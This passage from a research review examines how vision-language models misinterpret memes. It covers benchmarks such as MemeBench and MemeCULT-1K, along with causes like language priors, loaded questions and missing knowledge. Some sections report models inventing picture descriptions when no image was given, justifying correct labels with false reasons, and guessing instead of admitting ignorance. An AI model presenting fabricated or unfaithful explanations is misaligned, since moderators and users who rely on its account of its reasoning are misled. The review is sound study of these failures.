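*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines hallucination more generally as an error relative to a reference world, meaning whatever counts as true for the task, and asks researchers to state which world they are using. *HalluWorld* (2026), a test based on the same idea, also specifies what the model can observe and includes a "conflict policy" for handling sources that disagree. For a summary, the policy can be as simple as always following the document. Memes are harder because the conflict between words and image may itself convey the meaning. With the traffic jam meme from the first section, trusting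 the words would produce a literal reading, and trusting the photograph would lose the sarcasm.

An outside fact can reasonably count as knowledge if it is true and something in the meme makes it relevant. The reference to Caesar meets both conditions because the words on the cat meme parody his. The reference to the chaos of planning does not count because nothing in the Success Kid meme makes it relevant. In the cricketer example, a name is relevant, but the interpretation gives the wrong one.

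Memes often rely on what people believe, and an interpretation can report such a belief correctly even if the belief is false or unfair. The Oscar joke, for example, depends on a popular view that Zhuge Liang's grief was an act, and an interpretation can correctly report that view whether or not it is fair to him. Similarly, "this meme relies on the idea that the group is lazy" may be a true statement about a meme, but without its first few words it becomes a false claim about the group. mPLUG-Owl's Pride march interpretation blurred this distinction by treating the crowd as a possible cause for concern instead of attributing that view to whoever made the meme.

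### Can an interpretation be wrong if people disagree?

Zhou and colleagues found two memes on which a model's label differed from the reference but its explanation seemed fine. The reference label for both was "not sarcastic". Gemma 3 27B explained the first as gently mocking people's continued enthusiasm for a behaviour that never changes, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B explained the second as mocking age limits on simple pleasures. Two raters agreed that both explanations met all seven of the study's criteria, including conveying what the person who posted the meme meant. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a minority label isn't necessarily an error.

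The way the dataset was made supports the raters' judgments. Its reference labels are majority votes of three crowd workers, so one of the three may have agreed with the model. The workers also graded sarcasm on a scale, and Zhou and colleagues counted even "little" sarcasm as sarcastic, so a small difference of opinion can change the label. However, one of the raters was the paper's first author, and the raters saw the models' explanations while judging the memes. A fluent explanation can make a weak reading seem obvious.

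Wang and colleagues avoided that influence by asking two people familiar with online meme culture to explain 150 memes without seeing the reference explanation or each other's answers. Another person then compared the explanations. The two new explanations fully agreed with the reference for 124 memes, partly agreed for 23 and conflicted with it for 3. The team later revised the reference for all three, so a conflict can mean that the reference is wrong.

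Agreement is probably lower for hateful memes. Wang and colleagues chose memes whose meaning someone could state explicitly and left out explicitly hateful ones. Even trained people sometimes disagreed with the official labels in the Hateful Memes dataset. Pan and colleagues have a separate category, "different interpretations", for reasonable model readings that differ from the annotators', largely over how harmful the meme is. For example, a model might interpret a meme as mild political satire when the annotators considered it harmful. Pan and colleagues accept that the annotations may be wrong in some of these cases.

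Most of these disagreements are about degree, such as whether teasing amounts to sarcasm or ridicule amounts to harm. People who disagree about that can still agree that the finger is lifting the cat's nose. An interpretation that gets the contents or a name wrong is wrong however people feel about the meme. When informed people disagree about the tone, it makes more sense to call a reading contested than wrong. A model that presents a contested reading as the only one leaves out the disagreement, which a moderator would want to know about.

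### Right labels with wrong justifications

A model can make any of the seven errors and still label a meme correctly, as happened with the Pride march meme. LLaVA-7B invented a phrase but gave the correct label "hateful", and the models that overlooked the spilled water were right that the meme was metaphorical. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a racist meme about Black children that GPT-4o mini correctly labelled hateful. The model justified the label by objecting to the meme's stock format, which is neutral, and ignored the words that made the meme hateful. A moderator who accepted this reasoning would remove the right post, but might then remove harmless memes that use the same format.

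Chowdhury and colleagues infer from such cases that the models based their decisions on the wrong reasons, but their evidence does not establish this. The prompt required the label first, so the justification could not have produced it. GPT-4o mini may have based the label on the racist words and then generated a poor justification, or it may have used a shortcut that is not visible in either the label or the justification. The moderator gets a false explanation in both cases, but the two problems would need different remedies.

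A model can also give the wrong label but the right explanation. Qwen2.5-VL 72B labelled the Success Kid meme sarcastic, then explained that it contained no sarcasm. Zhou and colleagues had also asked for the label before the explanation.

Accuracy on labels misses both kinds of mismatch. There are only two possible labels, so a model has a good chance of picking the right one for a bad reason, or for no reason at all. A result in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) shows how far this can go. LLaVA-v1.6 7B, a small open model, had a recall of 100%, meaning that it caught every hateful meme. Its precision, the share of memes it labelled hateful that really were, was 53.69%, and its overall accuracy was also 53.69%. With perfect recall, precision and accuracy can only be equal and below 100% if the model never labels anything harmless. In other words, it labelled every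 meme hateful. Yet its F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall, was

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5369 × 1 / 1.5369 ≈ 0.70

The model got a respectable-looking score of 0.70 even though it gave the same answer every time. The study also compared the model's reasons with human-written ones using ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, and they scored only 4.33 out of 100. But the human reasons were short phrases averaging about 32 characters, so a correct answer in full sentences could also have scored badly. The same reasons scored 97.39 out of 100 on BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning. Because the automatic scores differ so much, someone has to read the reasons to know whether they were any good.

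Even then, the result depends on what the reader compares the explanations with. Two of Zhou and colleagues' seven criteria test whether an explanation fits the model's label, and the other five test whether it fits the meme. LLaVA-7B's invented phrase would probably do well on the first two, because an insulting phrase is a good reason to call a meme hateful. The reader has to check the meme to see that the phrase was invented. The checklists in *MemeBench* record only whether an explanation covers each required point, so an explanation could cover them all, add an insult that isn't in the meme, and still pass.

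## How often do models get memes wrong?

The three main studies from 2026 all used models zero-shot. None measured the share of a model's explanations that contain something false, which is the figure a moderator would most want. Wang and colleagues counted complete explanations, Dipto and colleagues sorted faulty explanations by type of error, and Zhou and colleagues had people rate explanations for correctness.

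### How many explanations are complete?

Wang and colleagues published MemeBench in July 2026 with results for 26 models. It contains 768 Chinese memes from the video platform Bilibili and 485 English memes from Reddit and the meme-making site Imgflip. The researchers prompted each model to describe the picture and its text, name the characters and works involved, supply the background an outsider would need, and explain the joke.

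The scoring has four matching parts: Visual, Identity, Knowledge and Reasoning. For each meme, a person wrote a reference explanation, which Gemini 3.1 Pro converted into four checklists with about 12 items in total. An explanation scores 1 on a part if it covers every item on that checklist, and 0 if it misses any. Its overall success is the product of the four scores:

Success = V × I × K × R

An explanation therefore fails if it misses a single item. The Identity checklist is especially strict because it requires exact names, so "a boy with glasses" does not count for Conan Edogawa, the hero of a Japanese detective series. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 judge every explanation, and an item passes only if both models accept it. On a sample of 150 explanations, their combined verdicts agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as two people agreed with each other.

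The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed. The first row is for the two people who explained 150 of the memes.

| | Success | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7 | 86.0 | 68.7 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 72.5 | 58.7 | 55.1 | 60.7 |
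| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 3.3 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 39.7% of the memes, but an explanation can fail by omitting a detail, such as a character's name, without containing a hallucination. The two people failed 17% of the time, although their explanations rarely conflicted with the reference, so most of their failures were probably omissions. Some of the models' failures must have been omissions too. If passing three of the four parts is enough, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rises to 73.5%.

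The checklists also don't cover invented content, so the share of explanations containing something false could be higher or lower than 39.7%.

The four parts tend to fail together. If they failed independently, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate would be the product of its four scores:

0.923 × 0.746 × 0.697 × 0.767 ≈ 0.37

The actual rate was 60.3%. If failures were independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro would also have failed all four parts on only about 0.1% of the memes, or one or two memes. It failed all four on 3.4%, or roughly 40 memes. Some clustering is natural, since a model that doesn't recognize Zhuge Liang is unlikely to explain the joke about him deserving an Oscar. Because failures cluster, a moderator who finds one mistake in an explanation has good reason to distrust the rest.

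Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, passed the Visual part in about four-fifths of its failed explanations. Its most common kind of failure, on 12.1% of all memes, was to cover the visible contents fully and fail the other three parts. The visible contents are the easiest part for a moderator to check, so a moderator who compared such an explanation with the meme might notice nothing wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in a test that it helped to write and judge, which is a weakness of the study. However, it also came first when GPT-5.1 was the only judge. GPT-5.1 passed 72.7% of Gemini's explanations, whereas Gemini passed only 62.8% of its own. Lenient self-judging therefore doesn't explain Gemini's lead, though it may have benefited from checklists in its own wording.

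### Which mistakes are most common?

Dipto and colleagues published MemeCULT-1K in September 2026. They asked 13 models to explain each of 1,000 South Asian memes in one English sentence. They then analysed the faulty explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best closed model in the study, and Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. Both are Google models from 2025. The table gives each type of error as a percentage of a model's errors in a given language.

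| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hindi | Gemma 3 12B, English | Gemma 3 12B, Bengali | Gemma 3 12B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge gap | 16.3 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 34.0 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
| Entity misidentification | 41.3 | 23.1 | 39.3 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Linguistic failure | 13.0 | 19.8 | 15.5 | 21.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Literal interpretation | 9.8 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 22.0 |
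| Partial explanation of the humour | 9.8 | 18.7 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Hallucination | 7.6 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Visual grounding failure | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

These are shares of errors, not of all explanations. If a model explained 80 of 100 memes correctly and 10% of its 20 errors were hallucinations, it would have hallucinated on two memes. Dipto and colleagues do not say what share of the explanations were faulty, so the table doesn't show how often either model hallucinated.

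Hallucinations made up a smaller share of Gemma's errors than of Gemini's in English and Hindi, but Gemma may not have hallucinated less often, because it probably made many more errors overall. Three people rated explanations of 100 memes per language from 1 to 5, and Gemma's averaged 1.9. They did not rate Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they gave the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash an average of 3.9. The ratings took fluency and humour into account as well as cultural correctness, so they do not measure accuracy alone.

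The error counts behind the table also seem to be small. Gemini's percentages fit totals of 92 errors in English, 91 in Bengali and 84 in Hindi. If those totals are right, the hallucination range of 2.2% to 11.9% represents only 2 to 10 explanations per language. Dipto and colleagues warn that results within a single error category are indicative rather than definitive.

Even if every visual grounding failure were a hallucinated object, hallucinations would make up only 3 to 13% of Gemini's errors. Wrong names accounted for 23 to 41%.

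Gemma often lacked the background knowledge altogether, while Gemini more often recognized the kind of reference but picked the wrong person, event or work. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if this pattern holds more widely, better models will produce fewer vague explanations, and a larger share of their remaining mistakes will be specific and plausible.

### Do models find meaning that isn't there?

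In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported on eight open models from three families: Aya-Vision, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Two raters assessed the models' explanations of 90 memes. Among other things, they rated whether each explanation accurately conveyed what the person who posted the meme meant, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Both sizes of Aya-Vision and the smallest Gemma 3 model averaged below 2, which means that the raters tended to disagree that their explanations were accurate.

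Most models scored lower on correctness than on any of the other six criteria, and highest on covering the important parts of the text. Good labelling did not guarantee good explanations. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had the best average score for detecting figurative meaning, but raters preferred its explanations to the 32B version's only on faithfulness.

Models have a strong tendency to over-interpret memes. In one test, Zhou and colleagues gave the largest model of each family memes from a political message board and asked which of six kinds of figurative meaning, such as irony, metaphor or exaggeration, each meme contained. According to the reference labels, 495 of the memes contained none. The models recognized very few of these as literal and assigned one to three kinds of figurative meaning to most of them.

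Across the whole dataset, the three models found 82 to 88% of the figurative meanings in the reference, but only 24 to 28% of the labels they assigned were correct. The reference has 0.93 labels per meme on average. For Gemma 3 27B, with a recall of 87.5% and a precision of 24.4%, the number of labels assigned per meme must have been about

0.93 × 0.875 / 0.244 ≈ 3.3

The other two models also assigned roughly three labels per meme. Some of the extra labels may be defensible, because the people who made the reference agreed only moderately. The prompt also listed six definitions, which may have encouraged the models to look for matches. Still, differences of opinion seem unlikely to fully explain why the models assigned three times as many labels as the reference.

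Newer models also over-assign labels on a task closer to moderation. *IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,110 political memes in October. The models had to pick out the social identities in each meme from a list of 38, then identify whose side the meme takes and each identity's role. One meme presents a climate change denier as wise and a climate activist as a fool.

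Kimi K3 scored highest at naming identities in memes, with a macro-F1 of 52.8 out of 100, and Gemini 3.6 scored 52.0. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all identities, so rare ones count as much as common ones. Random guessing would score about 11. Averaged across identities, both models found about three-quarters of the memes that contained a given identity, but only about 45% of the memes they labeled with that identity contained it.

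People found this task hard too. On 214 of the memes, five untrained people averaged 49.4 across the three parts of the task, compared with 58.7 for Gemini 3.6. Bollici and colleagues had dropped memes on which their three trained annotators could not reach a majority, so political memes as a whole are probably harder than the ones tested.

Gemini 3.6 made two kinds of mistakes that would matter in moderation. It often labeled groups as villains when the meme gave them a different negative role, such as mocking them as foolish. It also swapped roles between opponents, which can reverse whom the meme attacks. Bollici and colleagues tested whether models can recognize how a meme portrays a group, not whether the models add stereotypes of their own.

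### Is the problem vision or knowledge?

Zhou and colleagues attribute most mismatches between explanations and memes to failures in extracting visual information. Wang and colleagues and Dipto and colleagues mainly blame missing knowledge. These conclusions are compatible because the studies used different models, memes and measures.

Scores on MemeBench varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 5 points of the human score on the Visual checklist, but was about 20 points behind on Identity and Knowledge. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is similar in size to the smaller models that Zhou and colleagues tested, was 63 points behind on the Visual checklist. It did even worse on Knowledge, but it failed the Visual checklist on two-thirds of the memes, so it clearly has trouble with the picture as well.

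Recent models also do well on ordinary pictures. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames of complex social situations. The older captioning models often missed, misidentified or invented objects in the film frames. The newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost no such errors. However, they had few chances to make them, because they were told to write a single sentence and leave out irrelevant objects. Film frames also lack the edits and overlaid text that complicate memes.

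The choice of memes also affects how often models get them wrong. Wang and colleagues selected memes that require cultural knowledge. The memes in MemeBench refer to 2,072 characters, works and other named things, and 87% of these appear in only one meme, so a model gains little from knowing a few famous characters. Zhou and colleagues drew their memes from datasets about sarcasm, metaphor and other figurative meaning, where a visual detail such as the position of a finger can determine the interpretation.

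Finally, each study was better equipped to detect the cause it identified. Zhou and colleagues' seven criteria include completeness for the picture and for the text, but not background knowledge, so a gap in knowledge could lower the correctness score without being recorded as a separate cause. Dipto and colleagues told the models not to describe visual details, which gave visual mistakes fewer chances to appear, and assigned each faulty explanation a single category, which could hide visual mistakes. They write that the rarity of visual failures confirms that perception is not the main bottleneck, but their study design cannot support that conclusion.

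MemeBench gives better evidence that knowledge matters, because it scores the four parts separately. In the median model, only 2.2% of explanations had the right names and background but still failed to explain the joke. So for memes that depend on cultural references, models mostly have trouble finding the right facts, not combining them. This may not be true of memes like the one about the $1,000 phone, which require understanding how people behave.

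### Differences between languages

On MemeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 76.7% of the English memes but only 49.9% of the Chinese ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.4% and 33.1%, and almost all the other models also did better in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Visual score was only 4.9 points lower in Chinese, while its Identity and Knowledge scores were 20.2 and 22.2 points lower. It could evidently describe the Chinese memes but often failed to identify what they referred to.

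A large part of the apparent language gap comes from subject matter. The two sets come from different websites, and anime, comics and games account for 59% of the Chinese memes and 36% of the English ones. This was the hardest subject for nearly every model. Within it, the gap between English and Chinese shrinks from 26.8 points to 17.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 20.3 to 6.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, even did slightly better in Chinese.

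Success rates also varied by subject. On the 68 memes about public life, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 75.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5 70.6%. On memes about anime, comics and games, their rates were 52.1% and 23.4%. A platform whose difficult moderation cases are mostly about news and politics might see better results than the overall scores suggest, although 68 memes is a small sample.

In Dipto and colleagues' study, the weaker models had the most trouble with Bengali. People rated GPT-5 Nano's explanations an average of 3.45 out of 5 for English memes and 3.67 for Hindi ones, but only 2.40 for Bengali. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.90, 4.00 and 3.75 for the same languages. A platform that chose a cheaper model after testing it only on English memes could miss much worse results in another language.

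People also struggle with memes from other cultures. *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed 621 American memes to 63 Chinese participants, who chose the right explanation from several options 58.8% of the time. Americans who tried to predict how foreigners would misread the memes often guessed wrong, which suggests people are poor judges of which references need explaining.

The 83% human success rate on MemeBench comes from people who know online meme culture. A moderator from another country might do much worse, so a model with a 60% success rate could still correctly explain things about a meme that its human reviewer doesn't know. That reviewer would also have more trouble noticing when the model was wrong.

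### Hateful memes and newer models

The scores from MemeBench and MemeCULT-1K may not apply to hateful memes. MemeBench excludes explicitly hateful memes, though some of its memes contain cultural stereotypes, and MemeCULT-1K excludes hateful and political ones. Zhou and colleagues checked 30 memes from the political message board and judged 17 potentially offensive, but they did not report separately how well the models explained those memes.

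None of the three studies measured stereotyping. MemeBench counts a wrong name the same way whether the model confuses two cartoon characters or blames a religious group for something it had no part in. A model with any given error rate could therefore stereotype a great deal or very little.

*HarmTrace* (2026) comes closer to measuring the errors that matter in moderation. It combines several public datasets of harmful memes and tests whether models can identify whom each meme attacks and where the target appears in the text and picture. The study found that a model can correctly label a meme harmful but name the wrong target, and that accuracy on the harmfulness label alone overstates models' performance. The Pride march case showed the same mismatch, but *HarmTrace* tested several models on many memes.

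Newer models have replaced those in the three main studies, and there is little evidence yet on how well the newer ones explain memes. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 visual benchmarks in September and found strong results in visual reasoning, video and several expert fields. Larger gaps remained in tasks that require specialized, fine-grained visual knowledge. Recognizing a minor character from a few drawn features seems to be such a task, so memes with obscure references may remain difficult even for models that do very well on other visual tasks.

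Models can still misinterpret memes when they have access to a search engine. *MemeMind* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), which shares several authors with MemeBench, tested the open model Qwen3-VL-235B on 1,000 memes about anime, comics and games. The model could search for text and images, but without further guidance on how to use these tools, it scored less than 6 out of 15 for recognizing characters, understanding the story and explaining the meme.

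## Why do models misread images and invent content?

In the formula for text generation from the first section, the probability of each token depends on the picture, the prompt and the text the model has already written. The model can make errors because the picture is unclear or unfamiliar, the prompt contains a false assumption, or the text so far contains a mistake. Even when the picture is clear, the language model's strong tendency to produce words that usually go together can outweigh what the picture shows.

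### When likely words beat the picture

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach. The model has to fill the gap in the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Suppose the words alone make "volleyball" 20 times as likely as "soccer", while the picture favours "soccer" by 5 to 1. If the model simply multiplied the odds, it would still favour "volleyball" by 4 to 1. If a clearer picture favoured "soccer" by 100 to 1, the model would favour "soccer" instead. Real models don't combine evidence this neatly, but the arithmetic shows how a likely phrase can outweigh weak visual evidence.

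The expectation that comes from words alone is called the language prior. To measure it, Fang and colleagues had each model fill the gap without the picture. They then compared the probability of the word it chose, w, with that of the correct word, c:

prior = P(w) / (P(w) + P(c))

In the hypothetical example above, the prior is 20/21, or about 0.95. Across 2,839 captions, all five small open models tested gave fewer correct answers when the prior was stronger.

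They also asked four of the models simple questions about the pictures to find out where the process broke down. When a model stuck with a wrong word, it could usually still confirm the right facts, such as that the women were playing soccer, but it correctly answered only 16 to 30% of questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?" When a model had used the picture to correct its first guess, it got 53 to 61% of such questions right. A model therefore had to reject the wrong answer as well as recognize the right one.

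Models that answered all these questions correctly rarely got the caption wrong. Their accuracy was only 2 to 8 percentage points lower when the prior was 0.99 or higher. Fang and colleagues sometimes changed an answer by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", which means much the same. These pairs show that an expectation can override correct perception, but not that it often does. The researchers add that language bias is harder to find in stronger models.

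A model can register an object's colour in an image but still answer with the object's usual colour, because the usual colour overrides it later in processing. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and some models answered "yellow". The researchers compared each model's internal numbers for the blue banana with those for an ordinary yellow one. In most of the models, the difference was about as large when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue".

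To check that these internal numbers affected the answer, the researchers replaced the numbers for the blue banana with those for the yellow one partway through processing. This changed the answer from the visible colour to the expected one in 60 to 84% of cases. Larger models followed the picture more often. InternVL2 favoured the visible colour 58% of the time with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 87% with 26 billion.

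*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) took the opposite approach and disabled a group of internal components. On colour questions, this changed 68 to 96% of the answers that followed expectation, but less than 8% of those that followed the picture. The effect was weaker for odder pictures, such as a cube-shaped watermelon. Together, the two studies are good evidence that language priors cause some errors and don't merely accompany them. But a banana's colour is hard to miss, so the results don't show that models also detect the small details that a meme's meaning can depend on.

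Models can give an answer that appears to rest on an image when there is no image, which *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls "mirage behavior." In *MIRAGE* (2026), models given no picture often described one that would justify their answer, and these descriptions were not noticeably different from those of real pictures. A moderator therefore can't take a detailed description as proof that the model used the picture.

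### Detail that gets lost on the way

An image encoder condenses a picture into a limited set of numbers, and small details may leave little trace in them. The language model then has to work with whatever information it gets. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) simulated a similar loss after encoding by removing the picture's tokens early in the language model's processing. On a hallucination test, the average answer from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, grew from 109 tokens to 268, while its score fell from 74.55 to 68.03. The study suggests that the model compensated for the missing visual information with language priors and extra reasoning, although answer length hardly changed in most other conditions.

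Older models made many of their errors in recognizing what was in the image. In their survey of nine models from 2017 to 2025, Murlidaran and Eckstein found that a 2017 captioning model mistook a doorway for a mirror and an early Gemini model mistook a wall lamp for a second gun. They also scored each description by how closely it matched the best human one. Error-free descriptions averaged 0.71, while those with a missed, misidentified or invented object averaged only about 0.4.

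Memorization is unlikely to explain why the newest models made almost no such errors, because they did about as well on 100 pictures that had never been online. When the researchers covered a third of a picture at a time, the parts that mattered most to a model's description still sometimes differed from those that mattered most to people. The researchers also cite work in which models struggled with orientation, counting and spatial relations. The cat meme from the section on types of error depends on such a detail, since the finger was lifting the cat's nose, not hushing the cat.

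Weak vision largely explains why models from 2023 misread images and invent content, but it explains less about the errors of 2026 models. This is partly an inference for memes, because the survey used ordinary photographs and film frames.

### Expected objects and loaded questions

Early research on hallucination mostly counted wrong objects. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects mentioned in a caption with a list of those in the picture. POPE, from 2023, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Both can show that a model hallucinates but are less good at showing why.

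*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) separated three possible causes by asking several kinds of question about the same picture. One picture shows a baseball game with a bat but no cap. A cap is a likely hallucination because caps and bats often appear together in photographs. The table gives results for five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using objects that human annotators labelled.

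| Type of question | Example | Average correct (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About an object in the picture | Does the image contain a baseball bat? | 95.5 | 92.5–98.6 |
| About an unrelated absent object | Is a statue present in the image? | 93.2 | 85.6–97.9 |
| About an expected but absent object | Does the image contain a baseball cap? | 69.8 | 54.6–86.8 |
| Assuming that the expected object is there | What logo appears on the baseball cap? | 40.2 | 6.3–64.8 |

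The models evidently recognized enough in the images to answer the plain questions. They made more mistakes when asked about an absent object that suited the scene, and the most when the wording implied that the object was there. To answer that last type of question correctly, a model had to point out that the object, such as a cap, was not in the image.

In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in October, including some much newer ones, by asking about absent objects that resemble something in the picture, such as a magazine when the picture contains a newspaper. Averaged over all models and settings, accuracy was 97% when the question was whether the real object was present, and 78% when it was whether the look-alike was. Accuracy fell to 44% when the question assumed that the look-alike was there, for example by asking where it was. When the same kind of question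 was about an unrelated absent object, accuracy was 73%. The resemblance and the false assumption together therefore lowered accuracy more than either did alone.

In the five models that Wang, Cui and colleagues tested both with and without asking them to reason before answering, reasoning first lowered accuracy on the hardest questions from 61% to 40%. They believe the models used the extra reasoning to turn weak visual hints into support for the false assumption.

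The strength of the visual evidence also matters. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the prompt asked models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but increasingly followed the prompt as the count rose and the picture became harder to check. Disabling a few internal components reduced these errors by at least 40%, which is good evidence that the models were copying from the prompt.

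Loaded questions can mislead people too. Wang, Cui and colleagues took their idea from the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that people asked about an object they had not seen were more likely to later report seeing it.

### Recognizing something and knowing about it

A model can process a picture accurately and still lack the knowledge to interpret it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters by where they arose. It uses nearly 7,000 factual questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. The set excludes every question that at least one of the models could answer from a blank white picture.

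For each question, the researchers checked whether the model recognized the subject in the picture. It had to answer yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it passed but still got the original question wrong, they asked again with the name included. "What year was this actor born?" became "What year was Tom Cruise born?" A correct answer the second time meant that the model had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it when the subject was pictured rather than named.

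| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings (% of questions) | Plants and animals (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognize the subject | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Recognized it and knew the fact, but could not retrieve it from the picture | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Recognized it but did not know the fact | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |

The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the four models. The best model answered only 34.9% of the questions in the first column correctly. Missing facts were usually the largest problem. One model recognized a moth called the pale tussock but placed it in North America, although it is native to Europe and Asia. In another case, the model mistook the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing. Misidentification of this kind is especially troublesome in memes, because a model that gets the name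 wrong also gets related facts wrong.

The recognition test was fairly easy, since saying yes to the right name takes less knowledge than coming up with it. Some of the failures in the bottom row may therefore be partly failures of recognition. Vo and colleagues warn that their categories describe how a model behaved in their tests and do not prove what caused each error.

Vo and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that a model can fail to retrieve facts it knows because it recognizes the subject too late in its processing. Although no one has tested this on memes, it could explain how a model might describe Zhuge Liang, the character in the Oscar meme, and know the story of the funeral, yet fail to connect them.

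Rare subjects are harder for models because they have seen few or no examples of them in training. Another cited study found that 16 models described Western concepts well but did poorly on Asian and African ones. MemeBench's results fit this explanation, since most of the characters and works in it appear in only one meme and models did worst on names and background knowledge. But the effect of rarity is hard to measure directly when developers don't publish their training data.

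### Why guess instead of admitting ignorance?

A model that doesn't recognize a character could say so. Common ways of scoring give it little reason to. MemeBench gives the same zero to an explanation that names the wrong character as to one that admits it doesn't know the name. If a model has a probability p of guessing right, a guess earns p points on average and an admission earns none, so guessing always pays. Suppose instead that each wrong answer cost c points. A guess would then earn

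p − c × (1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

If developers train or choose models using tests without such a penalty, they favour models that guess. This is a plausible cause of invented content in meme interpretations, though that is an inference. Experiments do show that models answer when they shouldn't. The missing pictures in *MIRAGE* are one example. Vo and colleagues mention a medical example in which models made diagnoses from scans too degraded to read and rarely reported the problem, even when the prompt asked them to.

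The prompt can also give the model no way to express doubt. Hee and Lee asked for exactly three sentences on every meme. Chowdhury and colleagues allowed only the labels "hateful" and "non-hateful", and their zero-shot prompt showed the required format with a sample answer that called a meme non-hateful because it "contains no offensive content and appears neutral". Qwen2-7B then wrote that the meme mocking a child with cancer "does not contain any offensive or discriminatory content". The resemblance may be a coincidence, but a model can easily copy a sample answer when its interpretation is uncertain.

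### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Once a model has written something false, it bases the rest of its answer partly on that statement. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) demonstrated this with text-only models. After answering a question incorrectly, a model usually defended its answer with further false claims. When shown those claims in a new conversation, the model recognized that they were wrong. It therefore had the knowledge to avoid them, but it had stayed consistent with its first answer.

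The same thing can happen with pictures. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave models simulated conversations that already contained a false statement about a picture, and their later answers got much worse. The models were fairly small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and had not made the planted mistakes themselves. *Remember-R1* (2026) describes a model that did make the original mistake itself. It invented a blue sphere, included it in its count, and so gave the wrong answer.

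Long answers may add to the problem by reducing the model's attention to the picture. Attention is the weight a model gives each earlier token when it chooses the next one. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that the share of attention on the picture fell to almost nothing during long reasoning, and rose sharply when the researchers showed the picture again. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports a similar shift of attention from the picture towards the instructions.

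*Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out that the material a model has to draw on grows with every token it writes, which explains some of this decline. With a 100-token prompt, a picture that takes up 500 tokens makes up 83% of the material at the start but only 33% after 900 tokens of reasoning. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what influences an answer, and Fang and colleagues cite studies in which increasing attention to the picture did not remove language bias. The decline probably matters little in a three-sentence interpretation, but it could matter more in current models that reason at length before they answer.

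### What makes memes harder

Memes put words directly on the picture, and models can rely more on those words than on everything else in the image. Zhou and colleagues tested how much models rely on each part by giving them every meme in three forms: whole, with the overlaid text removed, and as text alone. The table shows F1 scores for detecting two kinds of figurative meaning, irony and anthropomorphism (presenting an animal or thing as human). The irony scores are averages over the eight models tested, and the anthropomorphism scores are for the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B.

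| What the model received | Irony | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Whole meme | 61.7 | 54.1 |
| Picture only | 27.3 | 55.2 |
| Text only | 54.3 | 16.9 |

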